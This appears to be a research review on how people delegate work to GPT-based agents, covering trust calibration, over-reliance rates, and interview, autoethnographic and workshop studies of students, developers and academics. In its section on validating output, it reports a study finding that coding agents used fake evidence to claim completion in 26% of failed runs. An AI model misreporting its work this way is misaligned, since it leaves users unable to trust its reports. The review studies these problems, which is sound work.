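# How people relate to GPT-based agents at work: what field studies report about trust, delegation and over-reliance

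## How work is handed to a GPT-based agent: basic terms and the delegation framework

A GPT-based agent is a computer program that uses a generative pre-trained transformer (GPT), the type of large language model behind ChatGPT, to carry out tasks for a person. People use such agents at work to write and repair software, search documents, draft letters and prepare reports. A person who delegates work to an agent has to decide which tasks to hand over, how much to explain beforehand and how closely to check the results. Researchers in information systems, human-computer interaction and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have studied these decisions, borrowing much of their vocabulary from older research on autopilots and industrial robots.

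### From predicting text to carrying out tasks

A GPT works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model computes how likely each possible next token is, given the tokens so far. The program around the model picks a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this to produce essays, emails and computer code. During pre-training, developers adjust the model on a very large and varied body of text until it predicts tokens well, without preparing it for any particular job.

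A model with this training alone is good at continuing a text but less good at doing what a user asks, so developers add training on human feedback. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer people would prefer, and the developers adjust the GPT towards answers that score highly. Svensson and Keller (2024), in *Agentic Relationship Dynamics in Human-AI Collaboration*, say this training is meant to make responses more useful and safer, for example by getting the model to refuse to write a computer virus. They add that a GPT can offer little insight into how it reached a decision, even when a user asks. Its tone is also a poor guide to its accuracy. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that language models present fabricated content in the same fluent and often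 confident language as facts.

The context window is the most text a model can consider at once. Instructions, earlier messages, files and the model's own answers all count toward this limit, and text outside the window does not affect what the model writes next. Studies from the first years of ChatGPT call it the token limit. Context windows are much larger now, but a person may still have to repeat something they explained earlier.

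A chatbot returns text, and the reader decides what to do with it. To turn the same model into an agent, developers connect it to tools, such as a web search, a file editor or a payment form. When the model outputs a request to use a tool, the surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the context window, and the model predicts the next step from there. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) defines a language-model agent as a system that takes in its context, makes decisions and then acts. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) describes how coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can plan an approach, explore a body of code, run commands and change several files from one task description. An agent may already have changed a file by the time anyone looks at its mistake, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does no damage until somebody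 uses it.

OpenAI made the abbreviation GPT famous, but in this report it also covers Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and the models behind the Copilot assistants, which work on the same principle. Studies of those products therefore count as studies of GPT-based agents.

### The delegation framework

Information-systems (IS) researchers traditionally studied how people "use" software, with theories that treat it as a passive tool. In *The Next Generation of Research on IS Use*, Baird and Maruping (2021) argued that "use" no longer fitted systems that can start an action themselves and take on tasks with ambiguous requirements. They proposed studying delegation instead, with one person and one system as the basic unit. Their framework predates ChatGPT, but Svensson and Keller later applied it to interviews with student programmers who used ChatGPT and Copilot, and explained what its parts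 mean for a GPT.

An invented example illustrates all of the parts. An analyst at a heating company has a database query that adds up the month's invoices, and the total is too high. The query lists an invoice once for every payment, so a 900-euro invoice paid in three instalments counts as 2,700 euros. The analyst does not yet know this and considers giving the problem to an agent.

Each party brings assets and capabilities, which Baird and Maruping call endowments. The analyst's assets include knowing that some customers pay in instalments and roughly what last month's total was. The agent's assets are its training data, processing power and context window, and its capabilities include writing and testing a query within seconds. Both also have preferences. The analyst wants to finish by noon and weighs the time saved against the risk of an error. The agent's preferences amount to tendencies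 produced by training on human feedback.

In this framework, a delegator transfers rights and responsibilities for a task to a proxy, and the proxy accepts them. Here the analyst is the delegator and the agent is the proxy. The roles can also switch, since Baird and Maruping explicitly include delegation from a system to a person. For example, if the agent asks the analyst to find out whether cancelled invoices belong in the total, it is delegating that part of the task to the analyst.

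Tasks differ in the actions they require (cognitive, digital or physical), in their complexity and in how easily they split into parts. Repairing the query takes cognitive work to find the fault and digital work to edit and run the code, and it splits fairly well into finding, correcting and testing. Baird and Maruping consider the situation around the task in terms of outside incentives, how stable the requirements are, and how much of the system's state the parties can observe and control. An analyst who can open the finished report but not the underlying tables has little to check the agent's work against.

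Three mechanisms connect the parties to the task. The first is appraisal, in which a person judges what the other party can do. This judgement may be reasoned or emotional, and the person makes it partly by comparison with their own abilities. If the agent has found misspelled column names for the analyst before, that is some evidence of its ability with queries in general, but hardly any of its ability with instalments. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026), a study of language models in financial research, cites earlier work in which people delegated poorly when they could not observe the machine's strengths.

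Distribution is the act of handing the task to the agent. It can be a plain transfer ("fix this query") or a negotiation that sets rules, for example that the agent may read every table, may edit only this query and must report the total before and after the change. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents work from vague instructions, so users hand over considerable authority over how to do the task along with the task itself. A user who says only "fix this query" leaves the agent to decide whether to correct the query or delete the repeated payments from the database.

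After that, coordination consists of monitoring progress, answering questions and changing the rules, which takes the delegator's time and attention. It also depends on accountability, predictability and common understanding. The analyst is usually accountable for the result, even though the agent carries out the task. Predictability means that the parties understand the order of steps well enough to apply it to later tasks. Common understanding is the knowledge about the task that person and agent share at a given moment. In this case it is incomplete because nobody has told the agent about instalments. The analyst can add that information in one sentence if they notice it is missing.

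For developers who use coding agents, coordination has become a large part of the job. Park and colleagues watched 19 experienced developers work with their usual agents and had them draw their own workflows. The researchers identified seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, fixing by hand and updating reusable material. In the last stage, developers save guidance they keep repeating so the agent can reuse it and they don't have to rebuild a shared understanding for every task.

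Baird and Maruping distinguish three outcomes: reaching the goal, making progress and failing. Suppose the agent changes the query so that it counts each distinct invoice amount only once. The query runs without an error, the 900-euro invoice now counts as 900 euros, and the new total looks plausible. But another customer's 900-euro invoice from that month is now missing from the total. *Reading Is Not Using* describes this general type of failure, in which a system completes an intermediate step that the user can verify but still misses the objective.

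Feedback then shapes the next appraisal, but only through outcomes that people observe. If the accountant finds the missing invoice, the analyst will probably think less of the agent's database skills and next time ask for a comparison with the invoice ledger. If nobody finds it, the analyst counts the failure as a success and delegates more.

Baird and Maruping present the framework as a basis for building theories, and it does not predict how far one failure lowers an appraisal. Its list of outcomes also covers little of the agent's conduct. For example, an agent could get the total right but rewrite a table that another department depends on. *Babysitting AI Agents* therefore counts any departure from the conduct the user expected as a delegation failure, even when the agent would pass a technical evaluation. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) goes further on prevention and calls for clear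 roles and boundaries, reputation, and verifiable execution.

### Trust, reliance and their errors

An appraisal leaves the person with an expectation of the kind researchers call trust. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the result is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the agent produces. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and that intention leads to action only if circumstances allow it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. The analyst may also send off the new total despite doubting it, because time is short. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people may rely on a system for reasons unrelated to trust, such as saving time and reducing workload.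 Researchers therefore cannot measure reliance with a questionnaire about trust.

Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how reliable the agent is on the task at hand. Lee and See give examples of poorly calibrated trust. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. But some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the potential benefits. Lee and See also ask how finely trust follows differences in capability and whether it applies to particular functions. The second question matters for GPT-based agents because one program does so many kinds of work. An analyst who trusts the agent to correct spelling mistakes but not to handle instalments is better off than one who trusts it equally with every task.

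Most of this research assumed that a machine advises and a person decides. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, stress that delegating a whole task is different because the system may also plan and carry out the steps. The usual definitions of error still apply when the person accepts or rejects the work. Over-reliance is accepting it when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Ibrahim and colleagues use "over-reliance" more broadly to include delegating something that should not be delegated at all. They distinguish it from dependence, a lasting habit of substituting the system for one's own judgement, which could develop even if the agent never made a mistake.

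In another invented example, an agent gives a user 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. The user accepts 77 of the right answers and 18 of the wrong ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 77 | 3 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

Each error rate has its own denominator:

- Over-reliance rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers = 18 ÷ 20 = 90%
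- Under-reliance rate = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers = 3 ÷ 80 = 3.75%

The user caught only one wrong answer in ten, although the overall acceptance rate of 95% looks only a little generous for an agent that is right 80% of the time. Checking the answers made the result slightly worse. The user made the correct choice 79 times (77 acceptances and 2 rejections), while accepting everything unread would have given 80 correct choices.

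Even an acceptance rate that matches the agent's accuracy can hide over-reliance. If an agent gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, one user could reach an 80% acceptance rate by accepting only the right answers. Another could reach it by accepting 60 right answers and all 20 wrong ones, which makes an over-reliance rate of 100% and an under-reliance rate of 25%. Both users might correctly tell an interviewer that the agent is right about four times in five, but only the first can tell which answers to reject.

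Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure whether people relied on AI advice in the right cases. Thirteen reported over-reliance and eight reported under-reliance. About half used a stricter method that compares a person's answers before and after seeing the advice, which separates people who changed their minds from those who already agreed. This method seems hard to apply to agents, because someone who delegates a whole task usually has no first answer to compare. Raees and Papangelis also note that the output of generative AI often has no single correct version. For example, a repaired query may return the right total but be too slow to use.

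### What each kind of study can measure

Error rates like these come mainly from experiments, where researchers know which answers are wrong because they chose or planted them. Random assignment also lets them identify what caused a difference between groups. But the participants often don't do the work being studied. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, they were lay people or crowd workers, and seven experiments used a simulated AI. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) also objects that counts of accepted errors cannot separate reasoned reliance from blind compliance.

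Usage records cover real work, often in large amounts, and show which messages people typed and which actions they approved. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, notes that people's private beliefs and later decisions are largely not visible. An analyst who pastes the agent's new total into the report and one who first recalculates it by hand may leave identical records.

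Researchers can use surveys to ask many people the same questions and compare tasks. Wheeler and colleagues asked 289 US adults with experience of AI to rate nine scenarios each from a pool of 45. The ratings are stated preferences about imagined delegation, and people may act differently under a deadline. Interviews reach fewer people but reveal their reasons, such as why someone stopped giving an agent a certain type of task, as far as they remember and are willing to say. Observing people at work depends less on their memory. Park and colleagues observed developers who brought tasks from their own projects and thought aloud for about 40 minutes, but an accepted mistake would probably surface long after such a session ended.

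## Interviews with student programmers who used ChatGPT and Copilot

Svensson and Keller, of Lund University in Sweden, did one of the first interview studies of delegation to a GPT. They presented it at a conference in Honolulu in January 2024, a little over a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it describes how people worked with early chatbots. Students pasted code or an error message into ChatGPT, which had no access to the rest of their project, and copied what they wanted from the answer into their code. Some also used GitHub Copilot, which suggests code in the editor as a programmer types.

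### How the study worked

The interviewees were second-year students in a three-year information systems degree. They had experience with Java, C# and web programming, and had taken courses on databases and connecting systems. In the course under study, they designed databases and wrote software for fictional businesses. Their teachers encouraged them to use ChatGPT and Copilot. For one small assignment, the teachers required ChatGPT and banned writing code by hand so that everyone would try it.

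After the projects had been examined, Svensson and Keller emailed invitations and interviewed the 17 students who replied. The interviews took place over two weeks. Each lasted between 68 and 117 minutes, and together they took nearly 26 hours. All 17 students had used ChatGPT. Eight had also used Copilot, four of them only a little. One student had ten years of programming experience, some of it professional, but most had little experience outside the degree.

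The researchers labelled passages in the transcripts with categories from Baird and Maruping's delegation framework, such as endowments, appraisal and task complexity. They then looked for categories that repeatedly seemed to affect each other and found five such patterns, which they called dynamics.

Almost all delegation went from students to ChatGPT. Students judged what it could do, gave it tasks and did most of the coordination. They usually just handed over the task, but sometimes they first set rules, such as programming practices to follow. The closest ChatGPT came to delegating to students was occasionally asking them for more information.

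Fixed categories make the results easy to compare with the framework, but they leave out anything the framework doesn't cover. For example, if a student had mentioned fearing an accusation of cheating, that would probably not have become a finding. The study is also a weak test of the framework, because the researchers had no category for evidence that didn't fit it.

The 17 volunteers may have been more enthusiastic about AI than their classmates. The interviewer taught part of the course, which made it easier for them to follow the technical details. The students knew that nothing they said would affect their studies, but a student might still hesitate to tell a teacher that they had handed in code they did not understand.

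All of the findings rest on what students said. Svensson and Keller did not time tasks, examine the students' chats or test what they had learned. They don't report how many students described each dynamic. The paper contains 13 quotations from six students, and six of the 13 come from one student, whose words illustrate all five dynamics. The researchers say they reached saturation, meaning that further interviews had stopped raising new themes. This suggests the list of themes is fairly complete for this group, but it doesn't show how common any of them was.

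### Common understanding grows in the person and fades in the agent

Students asked ChatGPT to explain code they had found online, received from teammates or generated with ChatGPT. If they didn't follow an explanation, they could ask another question or ask for an analogy. What they learned helped them write the next prompt and judge the next answer.

ChatGPT and the student had less common understanding as the earliest parts of their conversation fell outside ChatGPT's context window. One student did not trust ChatGPT to keep track of the consequences of relationships between entities (the things a database stores, such as customers and orders). Suppose a student explains at the start that every order must belong to a customer. Much later, ChatGPT might write code that deletes a customer but leaves the customer's orders behind, and the student has to explain the rule again.

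Svensson and Keller identify two knowledge gaps. The agent's training data gave it the advantage in general knowledge, such as programming languages and common errors. Students had the advantage in knowledge of their own project, because its goals, requirements and current code were not in any training data. They had to give the agent this information and keep it up to date. Sometimes students were unwilling to do this coordination work, so they did not delegate.

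ChatGPT could write code that used techniques a student had not learned, leaving the student with no good way to validate it. One student had learned "the hard way" that this could waste a lot of time. Asking for an explanation helps only partly, because a person who can't judge the code may not be able to judge the explanation either. Students said they were most productive in areas they already knew well.

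For *Generative AI and Developer Workflows*, Stray, Moe and colleagues observed this problem at Sparebank1 Utvikling, a financial technology organisation with about 600 employees. They spent 25 days with two teams between May 2023 and February 2024, watching 49 programming sessions and interviewing 14 people. Less experienced developers often accepted code that used the wrong variables or could not be compiled (turned into a program the computer can run), and one of them wasted time troubleshooting such a function. Experienced developers were more selective. These observations don't depend on anyone's memory, but they mostly concern mistakes that are easy to see. Code that runs but gives a wrong result is harder for both the observer and the developer to notice.

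Programmers still need to validate output, even from better models. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers who work with coding agents. Of these, 59% rated understanding and reviewing code they had not written as very or extremely demanding, and 39% often encountered plausible but incorrect output. *Failure as a Process* (2026), an analysis of coding agents' runs, found that in 26% of failed runs the agent used fake evidence to claim results or completion.

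The gradual loss of project knowledge depended much more on the technology of the time. Agents now have larger context windows and open the project's files themselves, so developers no longer have to paste in each piece of code. Many also keep information between sessions, in instruction files that developers write or in memories that the agent saves automatically.

But these changes have brought new coordination problems. For *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 developers who regularly use coding agents on several projects, and went through their conversation logs and saved memories with them. Agents compress long conversations to fit the context window and lose some details. Five developers still re-explained the project at the start of a new session or passed on a handover document. Eleven could not tell which rules in their instruction files the agent had followed.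 One opened the agent's list of memories and found more than a thousand lines. Outdated entries could keep influencing the agent's work without the developer noticing.

In 2023, a student could assume that ChatGPT had lost the old instructions, but a developer now often can't tell whether the agent has lost an instruction, kept it or kept an outdated version. Zhang and colleagues also found that developers forgot agreements after a few days away from a project, so people can lose the common understanding too. The Lund students gave their interviews soon after an intensive course project, so they probably had less opportunity to notice themselves forgetting.

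The MemoSync system asks developers to approve new memories and shows them which ones the agent is using. In an experiment with 132 participants, its users did better on programming tasks than people whose agent had automatic memory or a shared instruction file. MemoSync users did more checking but did not report a higher workload. This suggests that the visibility of an agent's memory matters as well as its size, though the system's designers ran the comparison.

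Written project knowledge may also help less than developers expect. *Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes agents that lost coherence between sessions, forgot project conventions and repeated known mistakes. The remedy was a central set of rules, 34 reference documents and 19 specialised agents for a program of 108,000 lines. Vasilopoulos gives cases from 283 sessions in which this material prevented failures, but they come from a single project with no comparison. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a test of 288 runs in which instruction files changed the rate of correct results by no more than about 10 to 15 percentage points, so the files could still have been useful or done some harm.

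An agent with access to a project's files can see what the code does, but often not why the customer wanted it or what the next release must include. One developer whom Park and colleagues observed said that most corrections were necessary because the developer had left something out of the instructions.

### Perceived performance changes willingness to delegate

Students delegated more in areas where they expected ChatGPT to do well or had already seen it do well. For example, one student said that ChatGPT immediately spotted spelling mistakes in database queries and had largely eliminated the problem. A code editor may miss these mistakes because it treats a query inside a program as ordinary text. Successes like this student's, and the speed of the answers, made students more willing to hand over troubleshooting.

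Bad experiences made students delegate less. When a fault involved several parts of a system, such as a program, a database and a server, students had to paste in code from each part. They expected this to take a lot of effort and probably fail, so they delegated only some of the work or none. ChatGPT also struggled with errors discovered after its training data ended.

Students could rate an agent's knowledge and its ability differently. For example, ChatGPT could seem knowledgeable about graphical user interface design but not capable of doing it, and students who had seen poor results were less willing to delegate that work.

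Svensson and Keller say these accounts confirm Baird and Maruping's proposition that successful outcomes may make people more willing to delegate. The interviews fit the proposition, but they can't show that success caused students to delegate more. A student who liked ChatGPT from the start might both delegate more and remember its successes better. A later section covers experiments on how success changes delegation.

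This dynamic does not depend on the limits of early chatbots, though the students' opinions about particular tasks do. Agents can now search the web for recent errors and read several parts of a system without help. Someone who stopped delegating that kind of troubleshooting in 2023 may still think it isn't worthwhile, and would be slow to find out otherwise because they no longer see how well agents do it.

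People at work have other reasons to limit what they delegate. *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (2025) argues that product managers' values shape what they delegate, and its subtitle quotes the view that "accountability must not be delegated to non-human actors". A product manager might therefore keep a decision that an AI could make well. Students working for fictional businesses had less reason to worry about accountability, so their interviews may overstate how much delegation depends on the AI's performance alone.

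### Delegation lowers mental load

Students said delegating saved them the effort of typing, spelling correctly, planning the structure of the code and keeping that structure in mind. It also spared them from searching through web pages and adapting a general solution to their own case. Some delegated small creative jobs, such as inventing believable test data. One student said delegating made "light-years of difference", because explaining a fairly complex method was much easier than writing a basic one.

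Students could work for longer because the work took less mental effort. The same student guessed that an eight-hour session's progress would have taken about 30 hours without AI. Some students used ChatGPT more when they were tired, and spent longer trying to solve a problem with it before troubleshooting manually. This could increase the risk of over-reliance, since tired people are probably worse at checking the answers.

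Several students felt they had become lazy. The student with ten years of programming experience was afraid that ChatGPT made things so easy that "you do not have to think about it anymore", so the worry was not limited to beginners.

Developers in the company interviews made similar remarks. One told Stray and colleagues that accepting a good suggestion was "a bit lazy of me". Another felt much calmer with Copilot but was not sure the work went any faster. On average, developers estimated that the tools saved them 23 minutes a day.

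In a more recent survey of 203 developers, reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 83% also said agents reduced their workload, and 72% said agents reduced the mental effort their tasks required. Yet half of all respondents reported a lower workload and also rated at least five supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Both can be true if an agent removes a lot of writing and adds a smaller amount of difficult checking.

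*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) challenges the students' claim more directly. In a study of how people understand code, AI assistance increased workload for code of every size tested and at every level of experience. The paper's explanation is that participants still had to understand the code while also managing the AI and comparing its output with their own understanding.

The Lund students were mainly comparing reading code with writing it, so these results do not refute what they said. The results do raise the question of how carefully the students read, which can't be determined from self-reports. Looking over a finished method and saying roughly what it does may well be easier than writing one, but checking each step takes more effort.

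The type of work also seems to matter. *Beyond Productivity* (2026), a field study of professional developers, cites an earlier analysis in which perceived workload depended on how and how intensively developers used AI for a particular task. In another field study, *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026), engineers often got general or inconsistent results when they asked for complex documents or designs. They had to prompt repeatedly, and each attempt added to their mental fatigue. People using today's agents could feel the same relief the students felt at writing and searching less. But an agent that changes many files at once leaves much more to review than a chatbot that returns one method, so the students' experience is weak evidence about the total load now.

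### Success raises confidence

Students said that ChatGPT helped them get unstuck faster and that they were no longer afraid of getting stuck. When something went wrong, one student used to expect three hours on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, but now expected a solution in ten minutes at most. Others tried solutions and design patterns they would once have considered too difficult.

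Svensson and Keller report that this confidence extended to situations where students had no access to AI. They did not test whether students could do more on their own, and there is some evidence against it. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, participants who had used AI found a later quiz, taken without the tool, significantly more effortful. The paper suggests that they had skipped some of the mental work needed to build their own understanding.

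A developer in the company study was more optimistic. AI dealt with simple obstacles, so this person reached the harder problems sooner and felt they learned more from them. Both accounts could be right, because AI may help people who work through its answers learn faster but make those who only copy them feel more capable without becoming so.

Confidence can also make the validation problem worse by encouraging students to take on tasks beyond their level, where they are least able to recognise a wrong answer. This effect doesn't depend on small context windows, and a more capable agent may even widen the gap between what a person is willing to attempt and what they can check.

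### People break the agent's "thought loops"

Several students described ChatGPT getting stuck in what they called "thought loops", where it suggested one fix after another and then returned to one that had already failed. One student got out of these loops by telling ChatGPT that the current approach wasn't working and proposing a different cause. Even a wrong idea could help, because it led the conversation in a new direction that might be closer to the real fault. Students also said that giving ChatGPT more background information and rules could prevent loops.

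Svensson and Keller link the loops to the token limit, which limited how much of the problem ChatGPT could process. This is plausible for long conversations, since a model may well repeat a suggestion if the record that it failed is no longer in the context window. But it can't be the whole explanation, because agents with much larger context windows still repeat themselves.

In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) examined about 42,800 runs of a coding agent at Meta. They used a language model to classify the runs and found loops in 5.2% of them. Typical signs were three or more similar tool calls in a row, or repeated edits to one file. Loops were more common with Claude Opus 4.5 (3.6% of runs) than with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2.2%), even though Opus was better at following instructions. Newer models have since replaced both, so current rates may differ.

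*DeLoop* (2026) provides more direct evidence that the context window is not the only cause of loops, which it defines as repeated tool calls that return the same result. It finds that loops persist even when the agent has a summary designed to preserve its past actions.

The bigger change is that software can now break the loop instead of the student. Nanda and colleagues built a system in which a second model checks the agent's work at regular intervals. If the agent keeps reading a file that hasn't changed, for example, the system adds an instruction to use the contents it has already read. The user does not see this instruction, which serves much the same purpose as the student's prompt.

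A 15-day experiment tested the system by splitting Meta's live traffic into two equal groups. With the system on, engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session. For reasoning problems, which include loops, a language model classified the agent as recovered in 94% of runs with one correction, but only 74% of runs with several. So the automatic prompts often helped the agent recover, but engineers still intervened almost as often as they did without the system.

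Agents also need to recover from their own errors. In *Failure as a Process*, 71% of successful runs contained at least one error. In 92% of successful runs, the agent responded to at least one error signal before recovery became impossible, compared with 37% of failed runs. In 2023, the student usually had to notice that a fix had failed and change direction. Current agents can often do this themselves because they can run the code and read the error message.

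### From a university course to a company

Svensson and Keller argue that their findings are likely to apply in industry because the course imitated industry practice in its projects, requirements and tools. They accept that experienced developers might get better results, but see no obvious reason why the dynamics would be different. They recommend a study in industry to check this.

One reason for doubt is that, by their own account, early use of ChatGPT was possible in the course because the code was not secret and failure had relatively minor consequences. Neither is true in many companies. Students also don't have to maintain their code for years, so they may never discover the problems caused by accepting something they didn't understand.

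The study by Stray and colleagues comes closest to testing the students' accounts, since its developers used similar tools at about the same time. It supports what the students said about lighter work, fear of laziness, getting unstuck and difficulty with validation. But the developers were at first less free to experiment than the students. In May 2023 some seemed embarrassed when the researchers asked about their use of ChatGPT, and they became more open only later, when the company had a licence. Seven of the 14 interviewees named inaccurate answers as the main disadvantage.

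The company study also found that developers paid less attention to AI when they programmed with a colleague. If a pair had a problem, they first asked each other, then searched the company's internal chat, then tried Stack Overflow and Google, and used ChatGPT last. The Lund analysis was poorly designed to find this because its framework is built around one person and one system. Willingness to delegate to AI may depend partly on whether a colleague is available to help.

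Svensson does not seem to have published a follow-up, since the staff page *Björn Svensson* at Lund University lists only the 2024 paper. Two students in the same department, Simarmata and Pham (2026), have since studied delegation by professionals. For their master's thesis, *Designing Delegation in Requirement Gathering*, they interviewed six people in Sweden who work on software products and use AI to help write requirements. The interviewees delegated limited tasks whose results they could review, and they put their unwritten knowledge of the product into prompts, examples, documents and constraints. The sample is small and the interviewees did not write code, but they too had to supply the project knowledge that the AI lacked.

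## Self-observation and workshops: tool, partner or something between

Svensson and Keller could learn from interviews that a student felt lazy or had become more confident, but not reliably when the feeling began or what the student was doing at the time. Two other groups of researchers studied how people regard the system they hand work to, and tried to gather evidence closer to the moment of use. One group kept notes on its own work with chatbots for four months. The other compared what people said about a chatbot with the messages they had typed to it.

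### Four academics study themselves

In *GenAI and me*, Boulus‑Rødje, Cranefield and colleagues (2024) used collaborative autoethnography. In this method, several researchers study and write down their own experiences in parallel, including feelings that an outside observer could not see, and compare notes.

The four authors are senior academics who study information technology at Roskilde University in Denmark and Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand. In August 2023 they discovered that each of them had independently started using chatbots, and they decided to study their own use. For four months they kept track of their conversations with ChatGPT and similar systems, wrote reflective notes and met every two weeks to discuss them. They also used stored chats to reconstruct their earliest attempts. They sorted the material into themes, arranged these into a sequence of five stages,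 and then looked for theory to explain it. They illustrate the stages with short first-person accounts, which they wrote to represent their shared experience without saying whose they were, so a reader can't follow any one of the four through the whole sequence.

In the first stage, playing around, an academic with clashing deadlines tries the chatbot on a grant proposal and a set of field notes, mainly to see what it can do.

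Infatuation follows when the results are impressive, and users spend much more time with the chatbot. In one account, an academic sat up late revising a paper with the chatbot after losing contact with the human co-author. The academic enjoyed going back and forth over the phrasing and wrote that "you start to crave the feeling", but still thought of the chatbot as a personal assistant and not as a new co-author.

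In the third stage, committing, the academic settles on one chatbot and makes it part of the routine. One academic, who had lost a teaching assistant for lack of funding, bought a ChatGPT subscription in less than a month and compared the purchase to putting a ring on. In the account, ChatGPT is a "secret helper", kept secret partly out of guilt and partly because the rules were unclear. Two of the four academics had no institutional policy on generative AI, and the other two had provisional policies that banned students from using it. All four decided not to use chatbots for grading. They felt that students had a right to an academic's own feedback, and they didn't want to pass student work to AI companies.

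Frustration grows as expectations rise. One academic asked in Danish for a summary of a Danish document and got it in English. ChatGPT apologized and gave a Danish version, then answered in English again later in the conversation. The summaries were also too short, so the academic requested one subsection at a time and checked each result closely. In another account, an academic complained that the chatbot had begun to delete important details when asked to proofread, and had "gotten its own agency". The academics suspected that the developers had changed the model, but they had no way to check. A model can also give different answers to the same request, so part of the apparent change may have been variation they hadn't noticed before.

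The last stage is enlightenment and readjustment. By now the academic has stopped asking the chatbot for literature reviews and data analysis, and instead asks for extra references or points they may have missed in their own reading. In one account, the chatbot is an "imperfect partner". This stage repeats because the product keeps changing and the user has to adapt again.

In the delegation framework's terms, the stages describe changes in how the user appraises the chatbot. The infatuated user judges it by a few striking successes, the frustrated user by its failures, and the user in the last stage task by task. That looks like a move towards calibrated trust, but the four did not count the chatbot's errors, so they can't show that their trust came to match its accuracy. One account from the last stage gives some reason to doubt that it did. An academic asked the chatbot to draft an article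 on something they doubted they could study with the suggested methods, and the draft convinced them that the idea was at least worth discussing. The same account includes a warning that chatbots produce simplistic claims and fabrications.

### The work of keeping it going

Boulus‑Rødje and colleagues identify three kinds of work that occurred in all five stages. One is articulation work, an older term from research on cooperation that is close to what the delegation framework calls coordination. With a chatbot, it meant learning to write prompts, dividing a chapter into sections and checking what a summary had left out.

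Relationship work is what people do to keep a relationship going. Two people share this work, but here the academics did all of it. They had to manage their disappointment, lower their expectations and resist the temptation to start again with a different chatbot.

Identity work means adjusting one's idea of one's own professional role. During infatuation, the academic was still a writer but also became a sort of manager of the chatbot's text. During frustration, the academic felt like the chatbot's secretary instead, checking facts and cleaning up.

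The academics refused to delegate grading, no matter how well ChatGPT could do it. The delegation framework does not obviously account for identity work, which may help explain their refusal.

"Relationship work" is a more doubtful label. People also need patience with an unreliable printer, but they don't conclude that they have a relationship with it. The academics started from the view that AI systems are partners, studied themselves through what they call a relationship lens, and gave several stages romantic names. Their notes are good evidence that the experience had a strong emotional side, but they don't show whether "partner" is the right word for the chatbot.

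Regular notes show change and mixed feelings well. A survey of these academics during the infatuation stage would have found enthusiasts, and one during the frustration stage would have found people complaining that ChatGPT ignored their instructions. But four people can't show how common this sequence is. They describe themselves as open-minded and curious, and none of them gave up on chatbots, so the study doesn't show how such a relationship ends. They also say the research itself changed how they dealt with chatbots, as they discussed them with each other every two weeks. They expect the three kinds of work to apply more widely than the exact stages.

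Academics are also an unusual group to generalise from. They choose many of their own tasks, spend much of their time writing, and can usually decide whether to use a chatbot and which one. A claims handler whose employer has built an agent into the office software may never get a period of playing around with it, and can't switch to a competing one.

Interviews with a larger group offer some support. In *From playmate to assistant*, Retkowsky, Hafermalz and Huysman (2023) interviewed 31 people who had started using ChatGPT for knowledge work soon after its release. They identified several types of use and proposed a phase model that treats using generative AI as an emotional process. As the title suggests, people first played with ChatGPT and later worked with it, much as the academics did. A later article from the same group, *Managing a ChatGPT-empowered workforce*, describes ChatGPT as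 employees' "private knowledge assistant" and reports that managers find it difficult to see how it affects their organisation. Apparently, people outside universities also used ChatGPT as a "secret helper".

Both phase models are now mainly of historical interest. They come from the first year of ChatGPT, when almost everyone was a beginner and few employers had rules for using it. Early adopters are also people who wanted to try a new product. The excitement and disappointment could occur with any impressive new technology, and someone who starts a job today, after years of using chatbots at school and at home, might skip most of the stages.

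### Three workshops: what people said and what they typed

Notes about one's own feelings still depend on what the writer notices. Gulay, Picco and colleagues compared people's descriptions of AI with their chat logs in *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025). Between March and May 2025, they held three two-hour workshops with 22 qualitative researchers in total, who interpret material such as interviews. The team chose this profession because it expects people to do the interpreting themselves and may see outside influence as a threat to a study's validity.

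Participants first completed a survey about their attitudes to AI. The team then assigned each of them to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Perplexity and handed out three invented interviews with doctoral students about their supervisors. In one, a student finds their own ideas and diagrams in drafts under the supervisor's name. Participants used the AI to write a summary of three to five sentences and, optionally, one or two research questions. This part lasted 45 minutes, and participants spent the last ten walking around and reading each other's chats. Afterwards, they chose from 34 pictures the ones that best represented AI to them, explained their choices, and filled in worksheets about their feelings, surprises and concerns.

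Participants' descriptions varied widely. One compared AI to a powerful calculator, another to a car they were driving. A third said that learning to write prompts was like learning to ride a bike. Others compared AI to parrots, a mirror, or cats that are "wild animals inside". One said of AI agents that "they are people", because they could communicate like a human. Some participants wrote on their worksheets that they were surprised to see others "humanize the agents", so they had presumably expected their colleagues to treat the AI as a mere tool.

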